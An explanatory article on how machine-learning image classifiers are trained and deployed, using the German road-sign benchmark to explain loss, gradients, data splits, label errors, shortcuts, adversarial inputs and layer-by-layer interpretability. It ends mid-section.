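# How machine-learning classifiers are trained and used, and how crafted inputs defeat them

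## Two phases and the assumption that joins them

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters sort messages into wanted and unwanted, malware detectors sort files into harmful and harmless, and the camera software in a car sorts road signs into stop, yield, the various speed limits and so on. Developers now build most classifiers with machine learning. They collect examples labelled with the right answers, then run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers mostly match the labels. This adjustment is the training phase. They then stop adjusting the numbers and use the program on new inputs. This is the inference phase, which the US standards agency NIST calls the "deployment stage" in its reference document *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Adversarial machine learning is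 the study of how people deliberately defeat these programs in either phase, and what developers can do about it.

Rules for recognising traffic signs are hard to write by hand. A programmer could try to define a stop sign as a red octagon with four white letters, but red turns brown at dusk, a lorry can hide a corner of the octagon, and a distant sign may be only 15 pixels wide, too few to make the letters legible. Speed limit signs are nearly identical except for a digit. Early sign recognition relied on colour and shape measurements that engineers designed by hand. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes those systems as sensitive to changing conditions and in need of manual tuning. When a system learns from examples instead, the main work is collecting pictures rather than writing rules.

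### A dataset of German road signs

The standard collection of such pictures is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues built it from about ten hours of daytime video shot from a car on German roads in March, October and November 2010 (*Man vs. Computer*, 2012). They labelled 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes, then dropped every sign with fewer than 30 images and every class with fewer than nine signs. They kept only 30 evenly spaced frames of each remaining sign, because a slow car produces hundreds of almost identical pictures of the same sign. That left 43 classes and, by their count, 51,840 images.

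Other sources give a total of 51,839 images instead of 51,840, though the difference is unimportant. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts datasets, lists 39,209 images for training and 12,630 for testing, which add up to the lower number. One file is probably missing, since 51,840 is exactly 1,728 signs with 30 images each, and 39,209 is one short of a multiple of 30.

### One sign through both phases

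Suppose the car passes a stop sign and the 30 frames go into the training set. Each frame is a small picture, cropped to the sign with a narrow margin. The Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which distributes the dataset, supplies a table that lists each picture's file name, width, height, the position of the sign within the picture, and a class number. The picture is the *input*, the class number is the *label*, and together they make a labelled example.

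A team from the Swiss laboratory IDSIA won the 2011 competition on this dataset. They scaled every sign to 48 by 48 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so their program received a stop sign as a list of 6,912 numbers. The program was a committee of neural networks. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by stored numbers, called *weights*, adds up the results and passes them on. The layer sizes that Stallkamp and colleagues list imply about 1.5 million weights in a single IDSIA network.

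The last layer outputs 43 *scores*, one per class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. A standard formula turns the scores into *confidences*, which are positive numbers that sum to 1. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. If the stop class scores 5, no entry scores 3 and the other 41 classes score 0, the confidence is about 0.71 for stop and 0.10 for no entry. Confidences are rescaled scores, and the formula doesn't guarantee that a network is right 71 percent of the time when it outputs 0.71.

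During training, the label is used to compute the *loss*, which measures how wrong the output is, most commonly as the negative logarithm of the confidence for the correct class. With the scores above, the loss is about 0.34; if the scores for stop and no entry were swapped, it would be about 2.34. The *gradient* is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each weight changes, 1.5 million rates for this network. Training adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this over the whole training set. IDSIA went through the set about 25 times, which took about two hours per network. The same calculus can also give the rate at which the loss changes with each of the 6,912 numbers in the picture. Attackers use this second gradient, which ordinary training does not need.

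After training, the weights stop changing. When the network receives a picture of another stop sign, it performs the same multiplications as before, but computes no loss because the picture has no label to compare with the output. The output is a class number. The benchmark's answer format records it in a line such as "00000.ppm; 4", and in a car it goes to the software that controls the brakes.

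One can also describe the finished network geometrically. If a picture of a stop sign is gradually changed into a no-entry sign, at some point the two scores are equal, and one step further the answer changes. The *decision boundary* is the set of all pictures at which the answer changes from one class to another. Vassilev and colleagues note that most predictive models learn only such a boundary, not what the inputs in each class look like in general. As a result, the road-sign network will assign even a photograph of a cat to one of its 43 outputs, none of which means "not a sign".

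### Independent and identically distributed

The training procedure uses only the training pictures. The same-distribution assumption connects them to the pictures of the inference phase. A *distribution* here assigns a probability to every possible pair of picture and label, so it specifies how often a well-lit stop sign, a blurred one or a 30 km/h limit sign turns up. The assumption is that all examples, in training and afterwards, are drawn independently from one distribution. Statisticians abbreviate this to i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed", which makes two separate claims.

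"Identically distributed" means that the source does not change. If a third of the signs in the training set are speed limits, about a third of later signs should be too, and the lighting and camera should be similar. "Independent" means that one example gives no information about which example comes next. Pictures taken while circling the same block all day are not independent, even if each one is ordinary, because the same signs recur in the same order.

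Stallkamp and colleagues had to ensure both properties when they divided their pictures. They sampled at random within each class so that the class frequencies would match across the sets. They also kept all 30 pictures of a physical sign in the same set, because a test picture taken a fraction of a second after a training picture would test little more than whether the classifier had memorized the training picture. The pictures within the test set are still not fully independent of one another. One overexposed right-of-way sign accounts for more than 15 percent of the winning committee's errors, so those dozen or so errors are closer to a single failure.

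The source can change even when nobody is attacking the classifier. Zhao and colleagues trained 19 models on a worldwide collection of signs from which they had removed the German benchmark and all other images from its region, then tested the models on the German signs. Accuracy ranged from 90 to 95 percent. IDSIA's committee, which had trained on German signs, reached 99.46 percent fifteen years earlier. The comparison is loose because the newer models had to distinguish 454 classes instead of 43, but the difference between one error in 185 pictures and one in 20 or worse is large.

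### How an attacker breaks each half

An adversary can violate the i.i.d. assumption much more severely than a change of country does. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the written version of a lecture to security researchers, explains that an attacker can break either half of it. The attacker can send unusual inputs, so that the inputs are no longer identically distributed, or find one input that the model gets wrong and send it repeatedly, so that they are no longer independent.

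Most research deals with unusual inputs. A typical attack starts with an ordinary picture and applies whichever permitted small alteration makes the loss largest. The altered pictures follow their own distribution, which Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, calls p_adv, as distinct from the natural distribution, p_data. Each altered stop sign may look like its original, but the accuracy developers measured on p_data is no longer evidence of the classifier's accuracy on p_adv.

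Researchers conventionally make only small alterations to an input, but attackers need not. Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag with his phone, and a state-of-the-art vision model returned a single tag, "material". His family could tell that it was fruit, and guessed apple. Although he changed no pixels, he counts the photograph as an adversarial example, an input designed to make a model err, because he had looked for a setting that would produce the error.

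Repetition needs even less skill. In the "test set attack", which Goodfellow works through in the 2019 article, the attacker submits ordinary inputs until one comes back wrong and from then on submits only that one. With an error rate r, the first mistake takes 1/r attempts on average. A classifier with a 2 percent error rate therefore lasts about 50 attempts. If the attacker has 10,000 submissions in all, the remaining 9,950 are errors as well, and the error rate under attack is 99.5 percent. For m submissions the general expression is

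error rate under attack = (m − 1/r) / m

which approaches 1 as m grows, for any r above zero. The same sum for the winning road-sign committee, with its error rate of 0.54 percent, gives about 185 attempts and then an error rate of 98.5 percent over a run as long as the test set. To hold the attacker to 5 percent over 10,000 submissions, a classifier would need a natural error rate of roughly one in ten thousand. Goodfellow doubts that this is attainable for many tasks, since some inputs are ambiguous in themselves.

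The attack works because the weights are frozen, so the same picture gets the same answer every time. Developers freeze the weights because training updates are unreliable and can ruin a model, so they prefer to test one fixed version thoroughly and ship that. A classifier that picks its answers partly at random is also vulnerable, because the attacker can look for a picture that it gets wrong more often than right and submit that picture repeatedly. Goodfellow proposes a model that keeps changing after release. He offers this as a direction for research, with a toy demonstration, and concedes that nobody can yet verify in advance that a model which keeps learning will stay reliable.

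How much the repetition attack matters depends on whether the attacker can risk failing. Goodfellow contrasts an intruder trying to fool face recognition at a guarded door, who risks arrest with each failed attempt, with someone trying to fool a detector of faked images, who can probe it from anonymous accounts until one fake passes. The door becomes easy too if the face-recognition product is on sale, because the intruder can practise on a private copy. Road signs seem to resemble this last case. If a manufacturer installs the same frozen classifier in every car of a model line, anyone who buys one of the cars can experiment on the classifier in private, and a single altered sign at a junction then exposes every passing car of that line to the attack.

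### When the class list arrives in a prompt

Many current systems fit this description less neatly. A large model pretrained on images and text from many sources can classify road signs without being trained on a fixed list of 43 classes. CLIP, the subject of *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), is the standard early case. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, another does the same for text, and training makes the lists for matching pictures and texts similar. To classify a picture, the user writes each class name into a template such as "a photo of a stop sign". The answer is the class whose text list has the smallest angle to the picture's list, as *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) explains. The user can change the classes from one picture to the next.

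However, the user's input does not change the weights, and it does not always make up for missing training. Given only the class names, CLIP got 6.6 percent right on the 454 sign classes of Zhao and colleagues. After further training on labelled signs, it got about 95 percent right. Larger models do better without such training, though on a different test. In *SignReasoner* (2026), the best prompted model, InternVL3-78B, scored 68.0 percent on questions of traffic-sign understanding. *SignRAG* (2025) reports 95.58 percent for a system that looks up each sign in a list of 303 designs from the Ohio manual before it answers, but the test images were the manual's own clean, centred drawings, which are about as favourable as test inputs could be.

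For such a model the same-distribution assumption is already weak, since its training images did not come from any particular car's camera. The two breaks also apply here. An attacker can still alter the picture, and a combination of picture and prompt that once caused an error will tend to cause it again. The prompt is also a second input that can drift from the training data. Zhao and colleagues trained a version of CLIP on signs with class names only, then at inference added accurate descriptions of the traffic rule and the typical scene to each name. Accuracy fell from 95.5 to 67.4 percent with the same pictures and the same weights.

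## Training on labelled examples

Developers build a classifier with a fixed list of classes in six steps. They collect inputs, label them, split them into separate sets, choose an architecture, adjust the weights to lower the average loss, and decide when to stop training. Mistakes at any step can affect the finished classifier, and developers can detect few of them from the training figures alone.

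### Collecting and labelling

Pictures filmed on real roads include real blur, glare and dirt, but they also show signs in the same uneven proportions as the roads. About a third of the pictures in the German benchmark are speed limits. The simplest classifier that Stallkamp and colleagues tested easily mistook other round signs for speed limits, which they attributed to this imbalance. Rare signs are even harder to classify, because a camera car may pass only a few of them.

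Developers can also render training pictures. Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025), in *Synset Signset Germany*, generated 105,500 pictures of 211 German sign classes, including rare signs that the authorities introduced only in 2020. A generative network produces the dirt and wear, and a physical model computes the lighting. Rendering can supply as many pictures of each class as needed, but the same-distribution assumption then holds only to the extent that the rendered pictures match real ones. *Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data* (2020) describes an extreme case, training for the German benchmark from a single official drawing of each class.

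The main choice in labelling is between many cheap workers and a few trained ones. ImageNet, the most widely used collection in image classification, has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, so its makers relied on crowd workers with minimal training. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, point out that a picture's label was typically determined by the search query that retrieved it, even if something else dominates the picture. They relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures with seven annotators they had trained, who studied each class and wrote down a definition before labelling anything. Even so, the team had to revise its guidelines repeatedly as new borderline cases turned up, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun.

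### Splitting without leaks

Developers fit the weights on the *training set*, use the *validation set* to choose such things as the architecture and when to stop training, and keep the *test set* for a final measurement. The German benchmark puts roughly 50 percent of its pictures in the training set and 25 percent in each of the other two. A developer who compares twenty versions on the test set and keeps the best one has indirectly trained on the test set, and that version's score will be partly luck.

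*Leakage* means that information about the test examples reaches the training procedure. The German benchmark prevents the most obvious kind by splitting its pictures by physical sign. If its makers had shuffled individual pictures instead, each test picture would have had about 22 near-copies among the three quarters of pictures available for training. Stallkamp and colleagues question whether earlier work avoided this problem, including a classifier by Maldonado Bascón and colleagues that reached 95.5 percent on about 36,000 pictures of Spanish signs. That work used a random split that preserved the class proportions, but it is unclear whether the split kept pictures of the same sign together.

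Leakage is hard to notice because it makes every score look better. People discover it only when the classifier is less accurate on signs from streets the camera car never visited, or when someone splits the data again by physical sign, retrains, and gets a lower score.

### Choosing an architecture

Training does not change a model's architecture, which is the number and size of its layers and which numbers feed into which. In the 2011 road-sign competition, linear discriminant analysis, which draws flat boundaries between classes, classified 95.68 percent of the test pictures correctly. A random forest of 500 decision trees got 96.14 percent right. A single convolutional network, which applies the same small grid of weights across the whole picture, got 98.31 percent, and the winning committee of such networks got 99.46 percent.

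The simple method needs much less computation, which matters in a car, but it depends on engineers to choose good measurements of the picture. With a different set of edge measurements, its accuracy dropped to 92.34 percent. Convolutional networks work directly from the pixels, but their designers have little theory to guide them. Sermanet and LeCun, who built the 98.31 percent network, conceded that finding the best design for a task was still mainly trial and error.

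The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how well it will classify new pictures. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained several networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 for training. A small convolutional network with 1.65 million weights and a fully connected network with 1.74 million both classified every training picture correctly. On test pictures, the convolutional network scored 85.75 percent and the fully connected network 52.39 percent.

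### Average loss and the gradient step

Training looks for weights w that make the average loss over the n training examples small:

L(w) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁; w), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ; w), yₙ)]

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label, f(xᵢ; w) the model's output, and ℓ the loss on one example. Statisticians call the expected loss over the whole distribution the *risk*. Nobody can compute it, so training minimises the average loss over the sample instead, hence the name *empirical risk minimisation*.

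For classifiers, ℓ is usually the negative-logarithm loss from the previous section, known as *cross-entropy*. The number of mistakes, which the road-sign competition used to rank its entries, doesn't work as a loss for gradient-based training. A tiny change to a weight almost never changes that number, so its gradient is zero nearly everywhere and gives no direction for adjusting the weights. Cross-entropy changes whenever the model's confidence in the right class changes. It is 0.69 when that confidence is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. It also keeps falling after the answer is right, from 0.11 at a confidence of 0.9 to 0.01 at 0.99, so training continues to reward extra confidence on examples that the model already classifies correctly.

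The weights change by the rule

w_new = w_old − η · ∇L(w_old)

where ∇L is the gradient of the average loss and η, the *learning rate*, sets the size of the step. If η is too large, the step can overshoot and raise the loss. If it is too small, training takes needlessly long. Computing the gradient over the whole training set for every step would be expensive, so developers usually estimate it from a small random batch of examples, a method called *stochastic gradient descent*. For their small convolutional network, Zhang and colleagues started at a learning rate of 0.1 and reduced it by 5 percent after each *epoch*, meaning each pass through the training set.

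### One step by hand

A logistic classifier is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose one has to separate stop signs (label 1) from everything else (label 0) using two inputs, the shares of red and blue pixels in an image. It computes a score z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, where the *bias* b is a weight that no input multiplies. It then converts the score into its confidence that the image shows a stop sign, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

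Suppose a stop sign has input (0.8, 0.2), and both weights and the bias start at zero. The score is 0, the confidence is 0.50 and the loss is −ln 0.50 = 0.69. In the gradient for this model with cross-entropy loss, the rate for each weight is (p − y) times its input, and the rate for the bias is p − y. Here p − y = 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so the rates are −0.4, −0.1 and −0.5. With a learning rate of 1, subtracting these from the starting values gives w₁ = 0.4, w₂ = 0.1 and b = 0.5.

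The same picture now scores 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.84. The classifier's confidence has risen to 0.70, and the loss has fallen to 0.36. A second step would bring them to 0.79 and 0.23. The steps get smaller because every rate is multiplied by the error p − y, which is shrinking.

However, the classifier has learned little about stop signs. A blue sign with input (0.2, 0.8) now gets a confidence of 0.66 for "stop", mostly because the bias went up. Averaging over varied examples corrects this. If the first step had used both signs, with the blue one labelled 0, the two bias rates would have cancelled, and the step would have given w₁ = 0.15, w₂ = −0.15 and b = 0. The confidences would then be 0.52 for the red sign and 0.48 for the blue one, a small difference but in the right direction. If the training set has more examples of one class than the other, the bias rates don't cancel, and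 the model starts out leaning towards the more common class.

### When to stop

The training loss can keep falling after the model has stopped improving on new inputs. This is called *overfitting*. The weights increasingly fit peculiarities of the training examples, and the usual symptom is a growing gap between accuracy on the training set and accuracy on the validation set.

Zhang and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet whose accuracy on held-out pictures peaked at 63.16 percent, then fell to 59.80 percent by the end of training, when it classified 99.53 percent of the training pictures correctly. *Early stopping* means keeping the weights from the point where validation accuracy was best. The 3.4-point difference is only a potential gain, as they note, because they found the peak on the same pictures they used for the score. On CIFAR-10 they saw no benefit from early stopping.

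Other remedies make the training set harder to fit exactly. *Data augmentation* alters the pictures in ways that leave the label correct. The Swiss team that won the road-sign competition shifted, rotated and rescaled every picture slightly and at random in each epoch. *Weight decay* penalises large weights, and *dropout* switches off random parts of a layer during training. On ImageNet, augmentation alone raised held-out accuracy from 59.80 to 72.95 percent, and all three together raised it to 77.84 percent.

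### Networks that fit random labels

A good fit to the training set, with or without these precautions, does not prove that a network has found something real about the classes. Zhang and colleagues tested this a decade ago by replacing every training label with a random class, so that there was nothing to learn, and training standard networks without changing any settings. The table shows accuracies in percent, all without augmentation, weight decay or dropout.

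| Network and data | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional), CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (convolutional), CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100.0 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| Inception V3 (convolutional), ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

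The networks had memorised the labels, more than a million for ImageNet. Because the labels were random, test accuracy was no better than guessing. Training took longer than with true labels, but only by a small constant factor. The networks could also fit images of random noise. The precautions did not reliably prevent memorisation. With weight decay and dropout on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18 percent of its random labels, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

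The same paper proves that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples of d numbers each. For the road-sign training set, which has 39,209 pictures of 6,912 numbers each, 85,330 weights would be enough. A single network in the winning committee has about 1.5 million. The theorem does not cover that network directly because its architecture is different, but it clearly has plenty of capacity to memorise the training labels.

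A low training loss is therefore weak evidence of learning. The result also undermined the textbook explanation that networks work on new inputs because they are in effect simple models. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that a simple model could not fit random labels and so would have a high training error, whereas the training error in the experiment was close to zero. Zhang and colleagues left open why networks generalise when the labels are true, and researchers are still studying the question ten years later.

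### Wrong labels

Real label errors are less extreme than random ones, but they are common. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) made the first broad count in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, which examined the test sets of ten well-known collections of images, text and sound. They trained a model on each collection, flagged the examples whose label the model's confidences contradicted, and showed flagged examples to five crowd workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. About half of the flagged examples had wrong labels, which gives an average error rate of at least 3.3 percent. The rates ranged from 0.15 percent for handwritten digits to about 10 percent for a collection of quick sketches, with ImageNet at 5.8 percent.

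That method misses any error the model doesn't flag. Volkov and colleagues, whose annotators checked every ImageNet validation picture, found that about 12 percent of the labels were wrong, twice the earlier figure. One picture labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. A third of the pictures contain objects from several classes, so a single label can be correct but still arbitrary. Counts of wrong labels differ partly because people disagree about what makes a label wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared two complete relabellings of ImageNet's validation pictures and found that they disagree about whether the original label is right for 14 percent of the pictures.

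Label errors also cluster. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, found about 10.5 percent of labels wrong overall but 31 percent in the class "letter", mostly where letters are hard to tell from memos. Such clusters are probably worse for training than scattered mistakes, because a model can learn them as if they were a rule. Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this on the mislabelled pictures, where larger networks matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and the corrected labels less often.

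All of these ImageNet counts concern test or validation pictures. Volkov and colleagues make no claim about the training set, where errors are harder to see from the accuracy figures. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only a portion of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still reached perfect training accuracy, and the damage appeared only as a test error that rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. (Somebody may also corrupt labels deliberately, which is a separate problem.)

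Examples that many different models get wrong are a more useful sign of labelling errors. Guo ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's validation pictures and found 1,892 that every one of them misclassified. Among those with a clear verdict from the relabelling, 61 percent had a wrong label, compared with 11.1 percent of all pictures. Only 11 percent were correctly labelled pictures with a single labelled object for which no model named a class that was present. Selecting the same number of pictures by the classifiers' lowest average confidence in the label worked almost as well, and 58 percent of those had wrong labels. A developer with a limited budget for rechecking labels can start with the pictures that either method selects.

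### Shortcuts

A classifier can also fail when every label is correct. A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label in the collected data but not elsewhere. Researchers have documented many shortcuts in medical images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists diagnostic models that relied on the hospital where an X-ray was taken, the maker of an MRI scanner, surgeons' pen marks on skin, and chest drains. A chest drain is part of a patient's treatment, so a model that relies on drains will do badly on untreated patients.

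Testing whether a classifier relies on a misleading cue requires data with and without that cue. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes such a test for sound. The experimenters paired each of five target sounds with a background sound, for example birds with wind and cars with male speech. They trained one set of models on recordings that included the background and another set on clean recordings, then compared how many of the target sounds each model recognised. For four of the five pairs, models trained with the background did worse when it was removed, as expected if they had been relying on it. For the fifth pair, dogs with a ticking clock, removing the clock made no significant difference. A misleading cue in the data therefore doesn't always become a shortcut, and finding out whether it has requires a test.

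The road-sign results may show the same thing. Many of the winning committee's errors were on the right-of-way sign, a yellow diamond with a white border. The committee got about half of that sign's pictures wrong, the overexposed ones in which the yellow had mostly disappeared. People have no trouble with these pictures, because no other German sign in the set has that shape. This suggests that the committee relied on colour more than a person would, though nobody ran a controlled comparison to test this.

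Background is another likely source of shortcuts. When Volkov and colleagues cropped each ImageNet picture to its largest labelled object, their best model's accuracy fell from 91.4 to 80.6 percent. They think models trained on whole pictures probably cope badly with tight crops in general, and a whole picture also has more than one acceptable answer, so the drop may not be due to the missing background alone. The winning road-sign team cropped away the margin around each sign before training, which removed most of the background as a possible cue.

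Of the failures in this section, shortcuts are the hardest to detect with ordinary testing. If hospital and diagnosis are correlated in the whole collection, they are also correlated in the training, validation and test sets, so a classifier that relies on the hospital will score well on all three. Developers therefore have to guess which cue the classifier is using, then remove it or collect data from a source where it no longer predicts the label. A trained network can be repaired to some extent. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) mentions methods that retrain only the last layer on examples in which the cue and the label are balanced. But *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcut learning is spread through the whole network, with different effects in early and late layers, so there may be no single place to fix.

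The training procedure is working as designed when this happens. In the calculation by hand, the weight for red went up because the picture was red and the confidence was too low, and it would have gone up by the same amount if the red had come from a sunset behind the sign. Gradient descent strengthens any pattern that lowers the average loss, including patterns that people would not think of using. In experiments with artificial pictures, *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* (2023) found that networks of several designs picked out classes by their spatial frequencies, meaning how finely the brightness varies across the picture. A person would sort road signs by shape, colour and symbol, but if the fineness of the grain predicted the label in the training set, a network could lower its loss by using that instead.

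## How a deep network builds a class from pixels, layer by layer

Training produces a long list of weights, and a person can't learn from reading them how the network recognises a stop sign. But the arithmetic consists of a few simple operations repeated many times, and you can work through the first steps on paper. Finding out what the later layers compute requires experiments.

### From pixels to scores

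A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, or *filters*, across the picture. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the products. Take a filter of three by three weights, with −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. Its output depends on where the bright pixels (1) and the dark pixels (0) are:

| Patch under the filter | Sum of products | After the nonlinearity |
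|---|---|---|
| Right column bright, the rest dark | 3 | 3 |
| All nine pixels equally bright | 0 | 0 |
| Left column bright, the rest dark | −3 | 0 |

The filter measures how much brighter the right side of a patch is than the left. It fits at 46 × 46 positions on a 48 × 48 pixel image of a sign. The outputs form a grid, the *feature map*, with high values along every edge that is dark on the left and bright on the right. A *feature* is a property of the input, such as this edge, that the network computes and uses for its decision.

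The last column of the table shows the *nonlinearity*, a fixed rule that the network applies to each sum. The usual rule, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Without such a rule, extra layers would not let the network compute anything new, because two consecutive rounds of multiplying and adding are equivalent to one round with different weights.

Many networks then apply *max pooling*, which keeps only the largest value in each small region of the feature map. If a region holds 0, 3, 0 and 0, the result is 3, and it stays 3 if the edge moves by one pixel within the region. Pooling discards some information about position and makes the map smaller.

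Each second-layer filter slides over all the first layer's feature maps at once. Suppose the first layer also has a filter with −1 along the top row, 0 along the middle and 1 along the bottom, which outputs 3 where a patch is dark above and bright below. The left and top edges of the white bar on a no-entry sign meet in a corner. A second-layer filter can detect that corner with a weight of 1 on the left-edge map just below its centre, a weight of 1 on the top-edge map just right of its centre, zeros elsewhere, and a bias of −4. At the corner, the sum is 3 + 3 − 4 = 2. Along a straight edge, only one map is active, so the sum is 3 − 4 = −1, which the nonlinearity sets to 0. To detect the corners of a stop sign, a filter would need to combine one of these edges with a slanting edge.

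With each further layer, an output depends on a larger area of the picture. An output of the first filter depends on a 3-by-3 block of pixels. After 2-by-2 pooling and a second 3-by-3 filter, an output depends on an 8-by-8 block.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical full-size network for ImageNet. Its first layer has 96 filters, each with 7 by 7 weights for each of the three colours, or 14,112 weights in all. If every output had its own weight for every number in the picture, a single output would need 150,528. The five convolutional layers produce 256 maps of 6 by 6 values. The network passes these 9,216 numbers as one list through fully connected layers, where every output depends on every input, to get one score per class. The *softmax*, the formula used in the road-sign network, then turns the scores into confidences.

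### Attention instead of filters

A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, commonly 16 by 16 pixels each, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds information about the patch's position. Its layers then exchange information between patches through *attention*. From each patch's list, the layer computes three new lists: a query q, a key k and a value v. The new content for patch i is a weighted average of the values of all patches,

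outputᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢₙvₙ

where the weights aᵢⱼ are the softmax of the scores qᵢ·kⱼ/√d, and d is the length of a key. If there were three patches with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

A filter combines only neighbouring values, so a convolutional network needs several layers before the left and right rims of a large stop sign can affect the same number. A transformer uses attention, which can combine values from both rims in the first layer. Attention weights also depend on the picture, whereas a filter's weights are fixed. Both networks end with one score per class and a softmax. Nearly all the experiments below used convolutional or simpler networks, and their results may not carry over to transformers.

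### Edges, parts and objects

People often describe a deep network as progressing from edges to parts to whole objects. Zeiler and Fergus produced some of the best-known pictures supporting this description. They ran ImageNet's validation images through their trained network and, for each feature map they examined, picked the nine strongest activations. For each one, they set all other activations in the layer to zero and ran the network's operations approximately in reverse, back to the pixels. Max pooling cannot be undone exactly, so they recorded which position supplied each maximum and put the value back there. The result shows the part of the image that produced the activation.

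They found that layer 2 responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 to textures, such as mesh patterns, and to text. Layer 4 responded to features more specific to particular classes, such as dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects in varied poses, such as keyboards and dogs. This broadly fits the familiar account, but one feature map in layer 5 was active for pictures that seemed to have nothing in common. The reconstructions showed that it was responding to grass in the background.

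The method showed that the first layer of an earlier network had filters for very fine and very coarse patterns but few for those in between. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the filters from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7 pixels and moved them in smaller steps, and accuracy improved.

The visualisations are weaker evidence of what the network does in general. Zeiler and Fergus displayed a random selection of feature maps, with only the nine strongest responses for each, so the pictures don't show what produces a moderate response. A person also has to decide that a set of patches shows "dog faces". *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) calls this subjectivity a major limitation of visualisation, because the people who interpret the pictures usually invented the method.

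A feature can activate strongly without having much effect on the network's answer. Zeiler and Fergus tested this by sliding a grey square over a picture and recording the network's confidence in the correct class. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the confidence dropped sharply, and if the ball in the picture was still visible, the answer changed to "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in layer 5 was the text on the car, but covering the wheel reduced the confidence more. Covering parts of a picture therefore tests what the classifier relies on more directly than measuring activations does, though the network rarely saw grey squares in training.

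### Reading the weights

Visualisation shows what activates a feature, but not how the network computes it. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried to work out the computation from the weights of InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They call a group of features and the weights that connect them a *circuit*.

Their most thorough study is of a family of neurons that detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. A later curve detector takes input from earlier, simpler ones. Its weights from early detectors of the same orientation are positive along the shape of the curve, so it adds up evidence for short pieces of curve in the right places. Its weights from early detectors of the opposite orientation are negative. The corner filter above works on the same principle, with fewer inputs.

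Olah and colleagues checked this by generating pictures that maximise a neuron's output, and the pictures showed curves. They also rotated curves and found that as one detector's output fell, its neighbour's rose. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes a stricter test, in which the researchers set a network's weights by hand to match their account of the circuit. The network's curve neurons approximated the responses of the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. This is much better evidence than pictures alone, since a wrong account of the weights would probably have given different outputs.

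Higher up, the same network has separate pathways for dog heads that face left and right. The two pathways inhibit each other over three layers, and then a later neuron combines them to detect a head facing either way. Another neuron detects cars from windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. These connections support the familiar account that higher layers detect parts and objects.

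The order is not strict, though. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, a companion article by the same group found eye detectors and crude detectors for very small heads within the first five layers. Some features have no everyday name. One family detects boundaries between fine detail and smooth areas, which apparently helps find the outline of an object against a blurred background. One neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads "car" over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this *superposition* and suspect that it lets the network store more features than it has neurons, which works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

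Superposition makes circuits hard to read. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, one weight stands for 25 possible relations. The examples also cover only a tiny part of one network, and even the curve circuit has many small weights that nobody has explained. Olah and colleagues suspect that the same features form in most vision models, but they call their evidence "anecdotal". They had seen curve detectors and a few other low-level features recur in several architectures.

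### How separable the classes are at each layer

Another approach measures how well each layer separates the classes, without examining individual features. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) took the outputs of one layer at a time and trained a linear classifier, called a *probe*, to predict the class from them. They kept the network's weights fixed. If the probe makes few errors, flat boundaries are enough to separate the classes at that layer.

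They applied this to ResNet-50, an ImageNet network built from 16 blocks, each of which adds a correction to its input. The blocks fall into four groups, and all blocks in a group output the same number of feature maps. A probe on the network's input misclassified 99 percent of validation pictures. The table shows the errors for probes deeper in the network.

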